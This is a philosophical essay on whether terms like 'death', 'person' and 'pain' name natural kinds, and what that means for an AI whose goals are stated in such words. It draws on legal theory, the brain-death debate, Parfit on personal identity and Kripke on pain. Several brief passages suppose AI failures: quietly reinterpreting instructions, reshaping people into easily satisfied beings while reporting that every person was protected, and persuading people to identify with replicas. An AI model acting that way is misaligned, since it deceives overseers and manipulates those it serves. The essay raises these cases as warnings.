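Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, agrees that the two groups disagree but thinks the comparison with water can still hold. People defer to science about which kind matters for "water", but he argues that for "good" they defer to the best moral theory. People on both planets can therefore be talking about goodness even if the things they call good share no natural kind, as long as those things belong to the same moral kind. Väyrynen replies that if the two groups would never converge, even when they reasoned well and without bias, it is no longer obvious that they mean the same thing by "good".

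If Sayre-McCord is right, and "welfare" works the same way, the agent couldn't decide between Plan 1 and Plan 2 from brain research alone. The research could show exactly how A and B differ, but the agent would need a moral theory to know whether the difference matters.

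## What happened when law and medicine treated "death" as a natural kind?

Judges often face the same problem as an agent with an outdated goal. A legislature writes a law based on one understanding of the world, and a court has to apply it after that understanding has changed, perhaps when everyone who voted for it is dead. In 1985 the legal philosopher Michael Moore proposed that judges interpret the words in such laws the way Kripke and Putnam interpreted "water", and his favourite example was "death".

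### The organ statute

Moore imagined a statute that lets doctors take vital organs from dead people who had consented beforehand. As Collins retells it, everyone at the time, including experts, identified death with loss of consciousness and the stopping of the heart and lungs. Doctors later found that they could revive some people in this state. Suppose a woman who has agreed to donate her organs collapses without a pulse, and one surgeon wants to remove her heart while a colleague is ready to restart it.

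A judge who accepts the description theory has two bad ways to read the statute. If "dead" still means what the legislators associated with it, the woman is dead and the surgeon may proceed. If the judge substitutes a newer description, such as "beyond revival", she is safe, but only because the judge has changed the law the legislature passed.

Moore's solution was to argue that "death" had always named a kind of event, not the description. He wrote similarly of an earlier generation's use of "polio" that "their word meant, literally, more than they knew". On his view, a stopped heart was just a sign of death, as yellowness is a sign of gold, and doctors discovered that the sign was unreliable when they learned to revive people without a pulse. The woman was therefore never dead in the statute's sense, and a judge who protects her is applying the law as the legislature passed it.

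Moore took the same view of words that a statute explicitly defines. Bix, in *Michael Moore's Realist Approach to Law*, describes Moore's example of a law that defines a bird as a two-legged animal covered with feathers. A horse with a feather pillow on its back could meet this definition, because it is an animal, has at least two legs and has feathers on it. Moore thought that judges should treat such a definition as a first attempt to pick out birds, and ignore it where it fails to do so. This approach is also appealing for machine goals, because a precisely written goal can cover cases its designer didn't intend.

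### Whales and tulips

Flanagan (2013), in *Causal Legal Semantics*, revives a challenge that Stephen Munzer put to this theory. A legislature worried about overfishing forbids any boat to take more than 20 tons of fish a year from certain waters. Everyone believes that whales are fish, and a committee report lists whales among the creatures that need protection. People later learn that whales are mammals. If "fish" names a natural kind, the law never covered whales and whalers may take as many as they like, but most people would think that the law still protects them. (The story has a real precedent. An English statute of 1325 gave the king a right to "royal fish", which meant whales and sturgeon.)

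So the method that saved the woman without a pulse gives the wrong verdict on the whales. A judge who asked what each law was for would get both cases right. This weakens the organ statute as evidence for Moore's theory, because the law's purpose and the supposed nature of death lead to the same verdict there, and we can't tell which makes it seem right.

Moore and David Brink, a philosopher with a similar theory, both accept that a law's purpose can outweigh the literal meaning of its words. Flanagan objects that neither explains well how to weigh the two. Brink tells the judge to choose the outcome that best fits the rest of the law, but the judge would first have to interpret those other statutes, and each raises the same question. Moore tells the judge to weigh them on moral grounds. Against this, Flanagan imagines a legislature that restricted whaling only to oppress a minority who lived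 by it. Literal meaning and morality would then both favour the whalers, yet the statute would still plainly restrict whaling.

Bix argues that a judge can protect the woman without any theory of hidden natures. The legislators thought a single boundary separated the living from the dead. Doctors now distinguish the point when most bodily functions stop from a later point after which nobody can restart them. Allowing surgeons to operate before the later point would clearly defeat the law's purpose, whatever we call the earlier one. Moore anticipated this reply and thought a judge who argued this way would already be using Moore's notion of death to state the purpose. Bix considers that inference hasty, and I think he is right, because "don't cut up people who could still recover" states the purpose without using the word "death".

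Bix also thinks Moore turned a question about authority into one about meaning. Someone who knows no botany might ask for "lady slippers" and mean tulips. A florist who delivered lady slippers would follow the customer's words but not deliver what the customer wanted. How far judges should follow what lawmakers said rather than what they meant depends on a political theory about who ought to decide. Frederick Schauer made the related point that a judge who reads an old word in the light of new science has chosen to apply the rule by its purpose instead of its wording. That may be good policy, but it makes the law somewhat less predictable and gives the judge more power. An AI that reinterprets its instructions whenever it learns something is likewise less predictable and has more power, and its users may find out about the new reading only when it acts.

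### When the signs came apart

Moore expected science to find out what death is. Until the 1950s there was little reason to doubt that death was a single thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* explains that a destroyed brain could no longer drive breathing, so the heart soon stopped, and a stopped heart soon destroyed the brain. Doctors could therefore use whichever sign was easiest to check.

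Mechanical ventilators broke this connection. A patient could now lose all brain function and still have a pulse and look asleep. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating this condition, which it called irreversible coma, "as a new criterion for death". The committee had practical motives. Intensive care was expensive and did these patients no good, and surgeons had begun to transplant hearts. A surgeon who removed a beating heart from a patient who counted as alive risked a homicide charge. These motives don't show that the criterion was wrong, but they make the case different from the discovery that water is H2O, where nobody's criminal liability depended on the answer.

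Four criteria have had serious support:

- **Circulatory-respiratory:** circulation and breathing have stopped for good.
- **Whole-brain:** the entire brain, including the brainstem, has stopped working for good.
- **Brainstem:** the patient has lost both the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe, because the brainstem has failed. British doctors use this one.
- **Higher-brain:** the patient has lost the capacity for consciousness, even if the brainstem still drives breathing.

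The whole-brain criterion spread furthest in American law. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, developed the Uniform Determination of Death Act in 1980 with the national lawyers' and doctors' associations and a presidential commission (Bernat 2023, *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*). Under the Act, a person is dead if they meet either the circulatory-respiratory criterion or the whole-brain criterion.

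In 1981 the presidential commission explained why death could have two criteria by saying that each offers "a window on the same phenomenon". This is how a natural kind works, with several signs of one underlying nature. The usual account of that nature was that an organism dies when it stops functioning as an integrated whole. Defenders of the whole-brain criterion held that the brain does the integrating, so once the brain has stopped working, a ventilator only pumps air through a collection of organs that will soon fail.

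### Shewmon's cases

That was a factual claim, and in 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon, who had once defended brain death, published a search for counterexamples. He identified about 175 cases in which doctors had kept a body functioning for at least a week after a diagnosis of brain death, including one that lasted more than fourteen years. Some of the bodies healed wounds, some children's bodies grew, and some pregnant women's bodies sustained a fetus for weeks. A ventilator only moves air, so the rest of the body had to carry out these functions.

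Cases like these are a small share of all diagnoses of brain death, but we can infer little from that about how long such bodies could last, because hospitals usually turn off the ventilator or remove the organs within days. And 175 cases are more than enough to refute the claim that a body can't stay integrated without a brain.

Defenders of the criterion could drop it or change their account of what death is. James Bernat changed his account, proposing that death is the permanent loss of an organism's *critical* functions, those it needs for life, health and unity. The philosopher Michael Nair-Collins accused him of changing the definition only to save brain death from refutation.

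The dispute had practical consequences for families. In 2013, doctors in California declared a girl named Jahi McMath dead by the brain criterion. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law makes an exception for people whose religion rejects brain death. Doctors there declared her dead again in 2018, after her circulation and breathing had failed.

### Is there a biological fact to find?

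Several of the critics think that science has done just what Moore expected. Nair-Collins holds that biological death is "a matter to be discovered, not stipulated". Franklin Miller and Robert Truog argue that a living body constantly resists the tendency of things to fall into disorder, and that biological death is the moment when this resistance irreversibly fails. A brain-dead body on a ventilator can keep resisting for a very long time, so on this account it is alive.

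Moore's theory has an awkward consequence if Miller and Truog are right about the nature of death. Judges who followed it would have to conclude that the organ statute has never allowed surgeons to take a heart from a brain-dead donor, and that everyone who thought otherwise was wrong in the same way as people who mistook pyrites for gold.

In *A New Defense of Brain Death*, McGee, Gardiner and Jansen (2023) accept that there is a moment when the body can no longer resist disorder, but deny that biology shows this moment to be death. They imagine a tribe whose religion forbids touching the dying, and who count nobody as dead until every cell has stopped, which takes weeks or months. The tribe could hold this view while knowing everything Miller and Truog know about cells. McGee and colleagues argue that both the tribe and Miller and Truog are recommending where to draw a line, and that the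 facts don't require anyone else to accept either recommendation.

They say that even "gold" involved such a decision, when people made atomic number the test for gold. But that decision was easy, because atomic number explained the metal's colour, weight and chemistry, and nothing else explained them nearly as well. The candidates for death explain different things. The body's loss of its ability to resist disorder explains why corpses rot, while the loss of the brain explains why the patient will never wake or breathe unaided. A biologist who studies decay could reasonably say that the first change is the one that matters, and a daughter at the bedside could reasonably say it is the second.

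McGee and colleagues' comparison with blindsight is more convincing. People with blindsight sincerely report that they can't see, yet can score 90% on tests of whether they detect objects in front of them. Normally the report and the test agree, so either can serve as a sign of sight. In blindsight they conflict, and no further fact about the patients settles whether they are blind. An office deciding who qualifies for blindness benefits would have to choose one sign over the other.

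Alfonso Gómez-Lobo, a member of the President's Council on Bioethics, objected in 2008 that a new definition of death would just change the subject, as if someone redefined "triangle" to mean a figure with four sides. McGee and colleagues reply with triangles drawn on a ball. These have curved sides and angles that add up to more than 180 degrees, but they have enough in common with flat triangles that people could reasonably extend the word to them or refuse to. Chinese craftsmen had much the same freedom with jadeite. Because of this freedom, McGee and colleagues can't claim to have discovered that brain-dead patients are dead. To their credit, they say openly that they are slightly redefining the word.

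It is also unclear what dies when a patient dies. Lizza (2018) argues in *Defining Death* that whether something is integrated "as a whole" depends on what kind of thing we take it to be. This is the qua problem again, since pointing to a dying patient doesn't specify whether the thing about to end is an organism or a person.

### No single feature

Perhaps death has no hidden nature of the sort Moore and Nair-Collins were both looking for. In *Brain Death without Definitions* (2005), Winston Chiong argued that none of the proposed definitions of death quite works. A patient whose heart has stopped can remain conscious while a machine circulates the blood, and surely that patient is alive. A patient in a vegetative state is not conscious, as far as anyone can tell, but breathes without help, and hardly anyone would bury someone who was still breathing. So neither a heartbeat nor consciousness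 is necessary for life.

A determined definer could reply by combining features. The table compares four simplified definitions.

| Death is the permanent loss of | Conscious patient whose heart has stopped | Vegetative patient who breathes unaided | Brain-dead patient on a ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | Dead | Alive | Alive |
| Consciousness | Alive | Dead | Dead |
| Consciousness and heartbeat | Alive | Alive | Alive |
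| Consciousness and unaided breathing | Alive | Alive | Dead |

Both combined definitions give the answers most people accept about the conscious patient and the vegetative one, but they disagree about the brain-dead patient, the case everyone wanted a definition for. Adding ordinary corpses and healthy people to the samples wouldn't resolve this, because all four definitions agree about those.

Chiong concluded that death is a fuzzy concept, and that we can accept brain death only as a refinement of it. Some people are clearly alive and others clearly dead, and we may draw a sharper line between them without pretending it was always there. Boyd's theory of property clusters would lead us to expect something like this, because the ventilator disrupted the mechanism that had kept the signs of life together.

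Amir Halevy and Baruch Brody went further and proposed drawing different lines between life and death for different purposes. One might govern organ donation, another life insurance, and a third when doctors may stop treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the objection that nobody wants to hear that Grandmother is partly dead, but less dead than Grandfather. This is a fair point about what to tell families, but it has less force against the laws themselves, because each law could state the condition that matters for its purpose, such as the permanent loss of consciousness and breathing, without using the word "dead".

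### The attempt to revise the Act

American lawmakers recently tried to define death more precisely. One reason was that the 1980 Act requires the loss of "all functions of the entire brain", but some patients who meet every standard test for brain death still release hormones that the brain controls. Under a literal reading of the Act, these patients are alive. According to NYU Langone, Ariane Lewis, a neurologist there, thinks the Act should specify which functions matter and exclude hormone secretion.

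The Uniform Law Commission took up the revision in 2020. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* quotes one proposed wording, which required permanent coma, permanent loss of unaided breathing and permanent loss of brainstem reflexes. The Center objected that a person in a coma is by definition alive. That objection ignores the other two conditions, but the Center was right that the new wording would cover some people whose brains still had some function.

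A survey by Lewis found that medical organisations and patient groups both wanted changes but were deeply divided over which ones. Patient groups wanted hospitals to get the family's consent before turning off the ventilator of someone declared dead, and medical organisations opposed this. More neuroscience wouldn't have reconciled them, because they disagreed about who should make the final decision.

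The drafting committee suspended its work in 2023. According to Heartland Daily News, its leaders told participants by email that they would schedule no more meetings, but still hoped that "mid-level principles will become apparent". *By Statute or by Common Law?* (Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, 2024), written by the committee's chair, vice chair and reporter, described the effort as paused. In 2026 the Uniform Law Commission's *Drafting Committees* still listed the project as "not currently active", so the Commission's 1980 wording stands.

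*The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary in the Hastings Center Report on a historical article from late 2025, attributes the failure to the science. The drafters of 1980 had believed that brain death quickly leads to the death of the body. When their successors learned that the body can live on for years, they could not agree on what to do. Moore had expected judges to learn from new knowledge what "death" referred to. Instead, this discovery removed the main reason for thinking the Act's two criteria were signs of the same thing, without replacing it.

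### How irreversible is "irreversible"?

Meanwhile, something close to Moore's imaginary case has become routine. Many organ donors die after they or their families decide to withdraw life support. Surgeons wait for the donor's circulation to stop, then usually another five minutes to be sure it won't restart by itself. A machine might still restart it, but nobody will use one, because the decision to let the patient die has already been made.

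Whether a donor is beyond revival depends on what "beyond" means. Doctors may be unable to revive a patient because physiology rules it out, because the hospital has no suitable machine, or because the patient has refused treatment. Supporters of this kind of donation say that the loss of circulation need only be permanent, meaning that it won't reverse itself and nobody will reverse it. Critics reply that a decision not to revive people can't make them dead.

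Suppose two patients are in exactly the same physical state five minutes after their hearts stop. One has refused resuscitation. The other hasn't, and a team is on its way with a pump. If permanence is enough for death, the patient who refused is dead and the other may not be, though no examination of their bodies could tell them apart. This result is strange if death is a natural kind whose nature lies in the body, but much less strange if the rule is meant to settle when surgeons may begin.

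A newer procedure makes the word "death" even harder to apply. NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) reports that in November the US transplant system approved its first national policy on normothermic regional perfusion. Minutes after doctors declare a donor dead because circulation has ended, they attach a pump that sends blood through the organs again. Surgeons also block blood flow to the brain. A defender can say that the donor stays dead because the brain gets no blood, but that is an unacknowledged switch from the circulatory criterion used to declare death to a brain criterion. Critics quoted by NPR say that the policy does little for safety and leaves the ethical questions unanswered.

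Moore's theory would still keep a surgeon, or a literal-minded machine, from treating a collapsed woman as dead merely because she shows what an earlier generation took for the signs of death. But it can't settle whether "dead" in the statute means the loss of circulation, of brain function or of the body's resistance to disorder, because all three are real changes that the old samples shared. Even temporal externalism, which lets later usage decide the meaning, can't settle it while later users disagree.

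If an agent managing organ donation followed the cautious policy that worked for Newton's "mass", and accepted only donors who were dead by every criterion, people on the waiting list would die. Many hearts and livers would be too damaged to use by the time every criterion was met. No reading of "dead" is safe for everyone, so people have to decide how to weigh the donor's protection against the lives of those waiting. The agent should follow the rule they choose, and treat it as a decision they can change rather than as its own discovery about what death really is.

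## Does the comparison hold for persons?

An agent that protects people has to know which things are people, when a person has died, and whether the patient who wakes up after an operation is the one who went to sleep. The comparison with "water" looks promising for "person", because children learn the word from samples and almost all the samples are human beings.

What kind of thing a person is and what makes someone the same person over time are separate questions, and "same" is ambiguous. When a man's character changes after an accident, his wife may say that he is no longer the same person, but she doesn't mean that he has died and someone else has replaced him. Parfit's *The Unimportance of Identity* points out that two white billiard balls can be exactly alike without being one ball, and that a white ball painted red is still the same ball. An agent that protects persons needs to know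 first whether someone still exists, and only then how much they have changed.

### Human animals

The comparison works best if persons are animals. Wiggins (1976), in *Locke, Butler and the Stream of Consciousness*, applied Putnam's account of kind words to "person". On that account, something is a frog if the best scientific theory groups it with normal samples of frogs. That theory includes laws about how frogs develop, so it also helps settle whether something is still the same frog. Whoever first watched a tadpole turn into a frog was therefore discovering something about frogs rather than deciding how to use the word.

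Artefacts are different, because people group clocks by what they do and there are no natural laws about clocks. If a watchmaker takes apart six watches and mixes up the parts while reassembling them, there may be nothing to discover about which watch is which, so people may have to decide. Wiggins thought almost nobody believes that the identity of people can be decided in this way.

Wiggins proposed that a person is an animal of a species whose typical members can think, reason and recognise themselves as the same thinker at different times. He didn't equate "person" with "human being", and dolphins might qualify. Because the definition concerns typical members, someone who loses these abilities is still a person. Wiggins's example is the dancer Vaslav Nijinsky. Late in Nijinsky's madness, his friends tried to revive his memory by playing music from the ballets he had danced. They were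 surely right to think that he was still there to be helped.

In *An Argument for Animalism*, Olson (2003) defends the view that each of us is an animal. He argues that there is a human animal sitting in your chair, that it is thinking, and that you are the only thinking thing in your chair, so you are that animal. None of these premises is easy to deny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some animalists add that a person survives for exactly as long as the animal stays alive, which brings back the dispute over criteria of death.

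Olson also explains why most philosophers disagree with him. Suppose surgeons move your cerebrum, the part of the brain that supports thought and memory, into another head. Most people say you would go with it. But the animal would stay behind with an empty skull, perhaps still breathing. Nothing can be separated from itself, so if you would go with your cerebrum, you were never the animal. An animalist has to say that you would stay behind and that someone else would wake up with your memories.

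### Locke's concept and non-human persons

John Locke defined a person as a thinking, intelligent being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. This definition does not depend on flesh and blood. Locke's concept is often called forensic because he meant it for questions of reward and punishment. He thought that if a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body, the result would be the same person as the prince and accountable only for what the prince had done.

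On this view "person" stands for a role, and anything that fills the role counts as a person. Olson can accept that, because his claim is about what we are and not about what the word means. He allows that gods or angels might be people without being animals. Wiggins can't allow this, because he thought that only an animal could have feelings or purposes. He thought this gave rational grounds for denying rights to robots, though an artificially built animal could still qualify. An agent that used his definition would have no duty to protect the silicon Martians as persons, however much their minds resembled ours.

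But Wiggins had a good reason for keeping the animal in the definition. If being a person only means meeting a functional specification, the managers of a society could alter people by any means they liked without anyone losing their personhood, as long as everyone still met the specification. The managers would also stop distinguishing what human beings need to flourish from what they happen to want. A powerful AI could make the same mistake. If it used Locke's definition alone, it could turn people into self-aware, rational beings who were very easy to satisfy, and report that it had protected every person.

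Designers could avoid both dangers by using a definition like Locke's to settle who deserves protection, and each being's own nature to settle what protecting it involves. Cleeveley (2024) argues that even "I" can refer either to an animal or to a Lockean person. That ambiguity would make it rather like Newton's "mass". In ordinary life the two are always found together, so nobody has needed to say which one they meant.

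### Teleportation

In Parfit's best-known example, a machine on Earth records the exact state of all a traveller's cells and destroys the body. Another machine, on Mars, uses the record to build a perfect copy out of new matter. The person who wakes up there remembers pressing the button on Earth. Some people think this is just a fast way to travel, and others think the traveller has died and a replica has taken over.

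Parfit's teletransporter ends physical continuity but preserves psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character that link one day to the next. A chemist whose tests for gold disagreed would look for the underlying nature that explained both results. For a person, that underlying nature would be a soul. Parfit thinks souls might have existed and would have settled whether the traveller survives, since a soul either goes to Mars or it doesn't. But there is no good evidence for souls and some evidence against them. Without souls, he argues, a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and a series of thoughts, experiences and other events, a view he calls reductionism.

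To test whether there could still be a hidden answer, Parfit imagines a range of operations that replace more and more of his cells with exact duplicates. If surgeons replace none, he survives. Suppose that if they replace all of them, as the teleporter does, he doesn't. Then either there is a sharp boundary somewhere in between, where a few extra cells make the difference between survival and death, or in some cases the question of whether he survives has no answer. Trying the operation wouldn't reveal a boundary, because whoever woke up would believe that he was Parfit.

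Someone who thinks the replica on Mars is Parfit can avoid the boundary problem in this example, so Parfit adds another. This time the new cells are also less and less like his own, until the last operation produces a replica of Greta Garbo. That replica clearly isn't Parfit, so the boundary problem returns.

Parfit concludes that in the middle cases "Will that person be me?" is an empty question. The answer is neither yes nor no, and someone could know everything that happened without having an answer. He compares it to asking whether an audio system with half its components replaced is still the same system.

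He also considers whether it would help if persons were a natural kind. A biologist who sees an unfamiliar animal undergo a strange change may not know whether it is growing or reproducing. The answer depends on how that species naturally develops, which she could find out. If persons are a natural kind, some puzzles about them may have hidden answers of this sort. But knowing how human beings naturally develop would not help us work out what happens when a machine swaps half of someone's cells.

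Wiggins comes close to agreeing. He thought that, given the laws of human biology, we need not worry about minds that split spontaneously. But he wrote that enough interference could turn a person into an artefact whose identity was a matter of convention. Ferner (2014) argues that organ transplants already blur the line between natural things and artefacts on which Wiggins's theory depends. The hidden nature therefore helps least in cases of heavy technological intervention, which a powerful AI might carry out.

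### Fission

Teleportation leaves one candidate for the traveller. Parfit's division case, which Hidalgo (2024), in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?*, sets out clearly, leaves two:

1. People can survive the loss of half their brain.
2. So if surgeons moved one half into a new body and the other half died, the patient would apparently survive in that body.
3. Now suppose that surgeons move each half into its own new body, and both operations succeed. Two people wake up, and each has the patient's memories and character.

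The patient can't have survived as just one of them, because nothing favours either. The patient can't be each of them, because then they would be the same person as each other, and as Wiggins observes, one may shout while the other sulks. But it is also odd to say that the patient has died, when either half would have been enough by itself. (In an earlier paper Parfit considered a further description, on which the patient survives as one person with two bodies and a divided mind, and he didn't find it absurd.)

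Hidalgo compares this to a chess club that splits into a Tuesday club and a Wednesday club. If a member knows who plays where and on which evening, they have nothing left to find out about whether the old club survived.

Parfit defines being the same person as psychological continuity that doesn't branch, so neither of the two is the patient. This avoids the contradiction of two different people both being identical to the patient, but it is a rule for using the word. Whether the person in one bed is the patient would depend on whether the operation in the next room had succeeded, though this makes no difference to the person's body or mind. Parfit thinks the patient has little to fear, because each of the two will have the psychological connections that normally give people a reason to care about their future. In his view, division is about as good as ordinary survival because these connections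 matter rather than identity.

### Does ordinary concern need a further fact?

Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, claimed that most people have strong but false beliefs about what their own survival involves, and that giving them up might change some of our emotions and moral principles. Mark Johnston replied in "Human Concerns without Superlative Selves" that ordinary concern never rested on such beliefs. A superlative self would be a soul, or something else beyond body and mind that carried a person through life. A woman worried about what will happen to her in next week's operation didn't get that worry from a theory of souls, and needn't give it up on learning that souls don't exist.

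Parfit argues that personal identity just consists in other facts, and that when one fact just consists in others, only those others can matter. Johnston calls this an argument from below and objects that, if materialism is true, it implies that nothing matters, because every fact consists in facts about particles and no particle matters in itself. Hidalgo illustrates Johnston's alternative with a painting, which can be valuable in itself even though its paint and canvas matter only because they make it up. In the same way, a person's survival can matter in itself, and the continuity of brain and mind can matter because it makes up that survival.

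An agent that followed the argument from below without restriction would stop caring about people as soon as it learned physics and its ontology changed. If it followed Johnston instead, it would still care about people after the change, and would care about whatever they turned out to be made of for the people's sake.

Parfit answers by restricting his principle to cases where the link between the facts is conceptual. Someone who knows that several trees stand together on a hill learns nothing more about the hill on hearing that it has a copse. The restriction excludes particles, because a complete list of their movements, plus a good grasp of English, wouldn't tell anyone all the important facts about a person. He thinks personal identity is like the copse. Once someone knows all about the physical and psychological continuity, being told "that will be you" adds only a fact about how we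 use words, and it is irrational to treat language as more important than reality.

According to Hidalgo, Johnston replies that reductionism can't be a truth about concepts because we needed evidence to reject souls. Hidalgo thinks this reply succeeds, and recommends a more radical, Buddhist form of reductionism instead. But Parfit claimed only that the step from the continuities to "the same person" is conceptual for people who have no false beliefs about what persons are. That step can require no evidence even if we needed evidence to reject souls.

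Parfit describes a man who is partly paralysed and whose identical twin is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons could graft the man's head onto his brother's healthy body. On a strict bodily criterion, the person who woke up would be the brother, wrongly believing he was the paralysed man. Parfit thinks the man should accept anyway, because the life that followed would be just like his own with the paralysis cured. It would be strange for him to refuse because of a definition of personal identity.

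Johnston seems right that people can stop believing in souls and still care about each other. An agent could accept this and also accept Parfit's claim, which seems right too, that in cases like this one no one can work out what to care about from the words "same person".

Johnston later made survival depend partly on patterns of concern. According to *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death*, he now allows that someone could survive as both products of a division, and that extremely good people literally live on in the rest of humanity. This theory would be dangerous to build into an AI. If passengers survive teleportation whenever they identify closely enough with their replicas, an AI could make teleportation safe by persuading passengers to identify with them.

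### What people think would change a person

Parfit and Johnston disagree about what underlies ordinary concern. Strohminger and Nichols (2014) tested related beliefs in *The essential moral self*. In one experiment, 148 Americans read about Jim, who receives a partial brain transplant after a car crash and in most versions loses one mental ability. They rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). In another, 209 people judged how much someone would change after taking a pill that removed a single trait. In a third, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how much various changes had altered the friend's "true self".

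| Kind of change | Brain transplant (1 to 7) | Pill (0 to 100%) | Old friend (0 to 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 4.8 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Personality | not tested | 51.8 | 45.3 |
| Memories | 3.7 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Desires | 3.7 | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Perception | 2.7 (recognising objects) | 37.7 | 29.7 |

Jim's average score was 2.3 when the operation left his mind unchanged, and it passed the neutral point of 4 only when he lost his conscience. Locke's followers, who treated memory as central, might have expected amnesia to have the largest effect. Relationships also seemed to matter. In the pill experiment, losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69.0%, compared with 18.9% for celebrities.

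These results suggest that people think of each other as having a moral core. When 318 people imagined a soul moving into a new body, they expected moral traits to go with it more than any other kind of trait, and those who didn't believe in souls answered in much the same way. So people can reason as if there were a hidden self without believing in one.

The experiments can't show that such a self exists, and Strohminger and Nichols didn't claim they could. The findings don't fit one very well either. Heiphetz and colleagues (2018) describe evidence that people think they would change more by losing widely shared moral beliefs, such as those about murder, than by losing controversial ones, such as those about abortion. But a belief that Jim shares with all his neighbours can't be what makes him Jim. The answers also depend on who is judging. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that the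 extra weight given to morality is smaller or absent among people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy.

Some of the questions may also have measured change of character, which is what the wife meant about her husband. In the pill experiment, removing someone's criminality scored 64.8% and removing their empathy scored 64.3%. An agent that treated these scores as measures of survival would conclude that removing a person's criminality comes about as close to killing them as removing their empathy does.

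### Keeping the old model

Wei Dai's essay *Ontological crisis in humans* offers a reason why people manage so well without settling any of this. It begins with a robot that collects spare change around the house. The robot's goal is defined in terms of everyday objects, so when a prankster replaces its world model with particle physics, the goal no longer refers to anything in the model and the robot crashes. Wei Dai suggests that people who learn physics don't crash because they never translate their values into its terms. On his account, they still divide the world into themselves, other people and "dumb matter" in matters of value, and consult physics only when they need a better prediction.

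In this everyday model, pain is something like a tag attached to a person, so nobody has to work out which movements of particles amount to it. Wei Dai therefore doubts that losing faith in God is much of an ontological crisis, since the believer removes one item from the model and keeps the rest. This seems to overlook believers who based all their other values on God's wishes, but it is plausible for physics, since, as one reader replied, learning that apples are made of atoms doesn't make them any harder to eat.

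The essay also fits with what Parfit and Johnston found. If people track each other with something like labels, they will naturally feel that the label must end up on one body or another, even when they know every physical fact. And if their concern follows the label, it won't depend on a theory of what lies underneath. A designer could copy this arrangement by giving an AI a human-scale model for its goals and a physical one for its predictions. But Wei Dai expects the arrangement to fail in a future with many copies of the same person, or with merged minds, because the old model has no rule for where the labels go.

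### Copies and uploads

An upload would be a computer program that reproduced someone's mind by simulating their brain in detail. Suppose uploads are conscious and an agent aims to protect persons. What the agent should do depends on which account it accepts.

| Case | Persons are animals (Wiggins) | Persons are self-aware thinkers (Locke) | Psychological connections matter (Parfit) |
|---|---|---|---|
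| A traveller wants to use the teleporter | Stop her, because it will kill her | Let her go, because she will wake up on Mars | Let her go, because what matters will continue |
| A patient will never be conscious again | Protect her, because she is still there | There is no longer a person to protect | What mattered in her survival has gone |
| Someone wants to delete the only upload of a dead scientist | Allow it, because no person is involved | Prevent it, because it would kill her | Prevent it, because it would end what matters |

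Locke's followers and Parfit can disagree about copies. In another of Parfit's stories, a new scanner makes a copy of the traveller on Mars without destroying his original body. The traveller then learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. An agent that counted self-aware thinkers would record this as the death of a person, while one that cared only about psychological connections might record little more than the loss of a few days' memories. Few people in his position would find that reassuring, which is a good reason not to let an AI treat anyone with a backup as expendable.

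An agent that accepts uploads as persons still has to count them. Suppose one upload divides into two, and each of these divides again, leaving four. Wiggins described three ways to use "person" in a world like this, but he doubted that any of them could preserve the idea of an individual with a life story.

- **Each stretch between divisions is a person.** Four people exist at the end. Three others have ceased to exist, one at each division, so an agent that had to keep every person in existence could never allow copying.
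- **The whole family is one person.** Deleting three of the four copies would kill nobody.
- **Each complete path from the first upload to one of the last four is a person.** There were four people all along, and before the first division they shared a single mind.

Another reader of Wei Dai's essay asked in the comments what uploading would do to the principle that everyone's views should count equally. In an election, the family would have one vote or four, depending on how officials counted. Scanning every circuit wouldn't show which count was right, because all three descriptions fit the same events. An agent should therefore get people to agree on a counting rule before it makes any copies, because afterwards the copies would expect a say in how many votes they had.

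## Does the comparison hold for pain and conscious experience?

An agent can't decide how to treat an upload or a lobster without some idea of whether it feels anything. Kripke argued that pain doesn't work like water or heat, although his own account of reference makes it attractive to use the approach that worked for "water". That approach would start with the burns and toothaches from which people learn the word "pain", which presumably have something in common in the nervous system. If scientists found out what it was, an agent could look for the same thing in other bodies and in machines.

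### Kripke's argument about pain

Many philosophers of Kripke's time thought that pain was a physical state, and their standard example was the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. They compared "pain is C-fibre firing" with "heat is the motion of molecules". Kripke admitted to knowing virtually nothing about C-fibres, but intended the argument to cover any physical state:

1. "Pain" and "C-fibre firing" are both rigid designators. If they name the same thing, they do so in every possible world, so neither could exist without the other.
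2. Yet it seems possible for C-fibres to fire without any pain.
3. Such impressions can mislead. It also seems possible for molecules to move without any heat. What is really possible is for molecules to move without anyone having the sensation of heat, and people confuse these because they pick out heat by that sensation.
4. Nobody can explain away the impression about pain like this. The sensation of heat is one thing and heat is another, but the sensation of pain is the pain.
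5. So unless someone finds a different explanation of the impression, pain is not C-fibre firing.

Kripke illustrated the difference by imagining God creating the world. To make heat, God only has to set molecules moving. Making creatures that feel the heat is a separate task. But after making C-fibres fire, God would apparently still have to make the firing feel like pain, rather than like a tickle, warmth or nothing. If so, pain is something more than C-fibres firing. Kripke thought this was a strong argument against the usual forms of materialism, but he didn't claim to have proved that no reply was possible.

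Oscar could mistake XYZ for water, but he could not mistake something else for pain in the same way, because anything that feels like pain is pain. A thirsty traveller may not care whether a drink is H2O, but people mind pain mostly because of how it feels, and on Kripke's account the word "pain" refers to that feeling. Preserving the referent of "pain" would therefore come much closer to preserving what people care about than preserving the referent of "water" would. However, the feeling would be hard to identify again in a new world model made of nerve cells or circuits, because such a model does not represent how anything feels.

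### One state and two ways of thinking about it

Physicalists, who think that everything is physical, usually reply that people have two ways of thinking about the same state. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, Papineau compares one of them to quotation. Someone who writes "cat" in quotation marks refers to the word by displaying it. Similarly, someone with a toothache can think "that experience" and refer to the toothache by having it, or later by imagining it. Philosophers call such ways of thinking phenomenal concepts. The other way is to think about the state as a pattern of activity in nerve cells, as a neurologist can.

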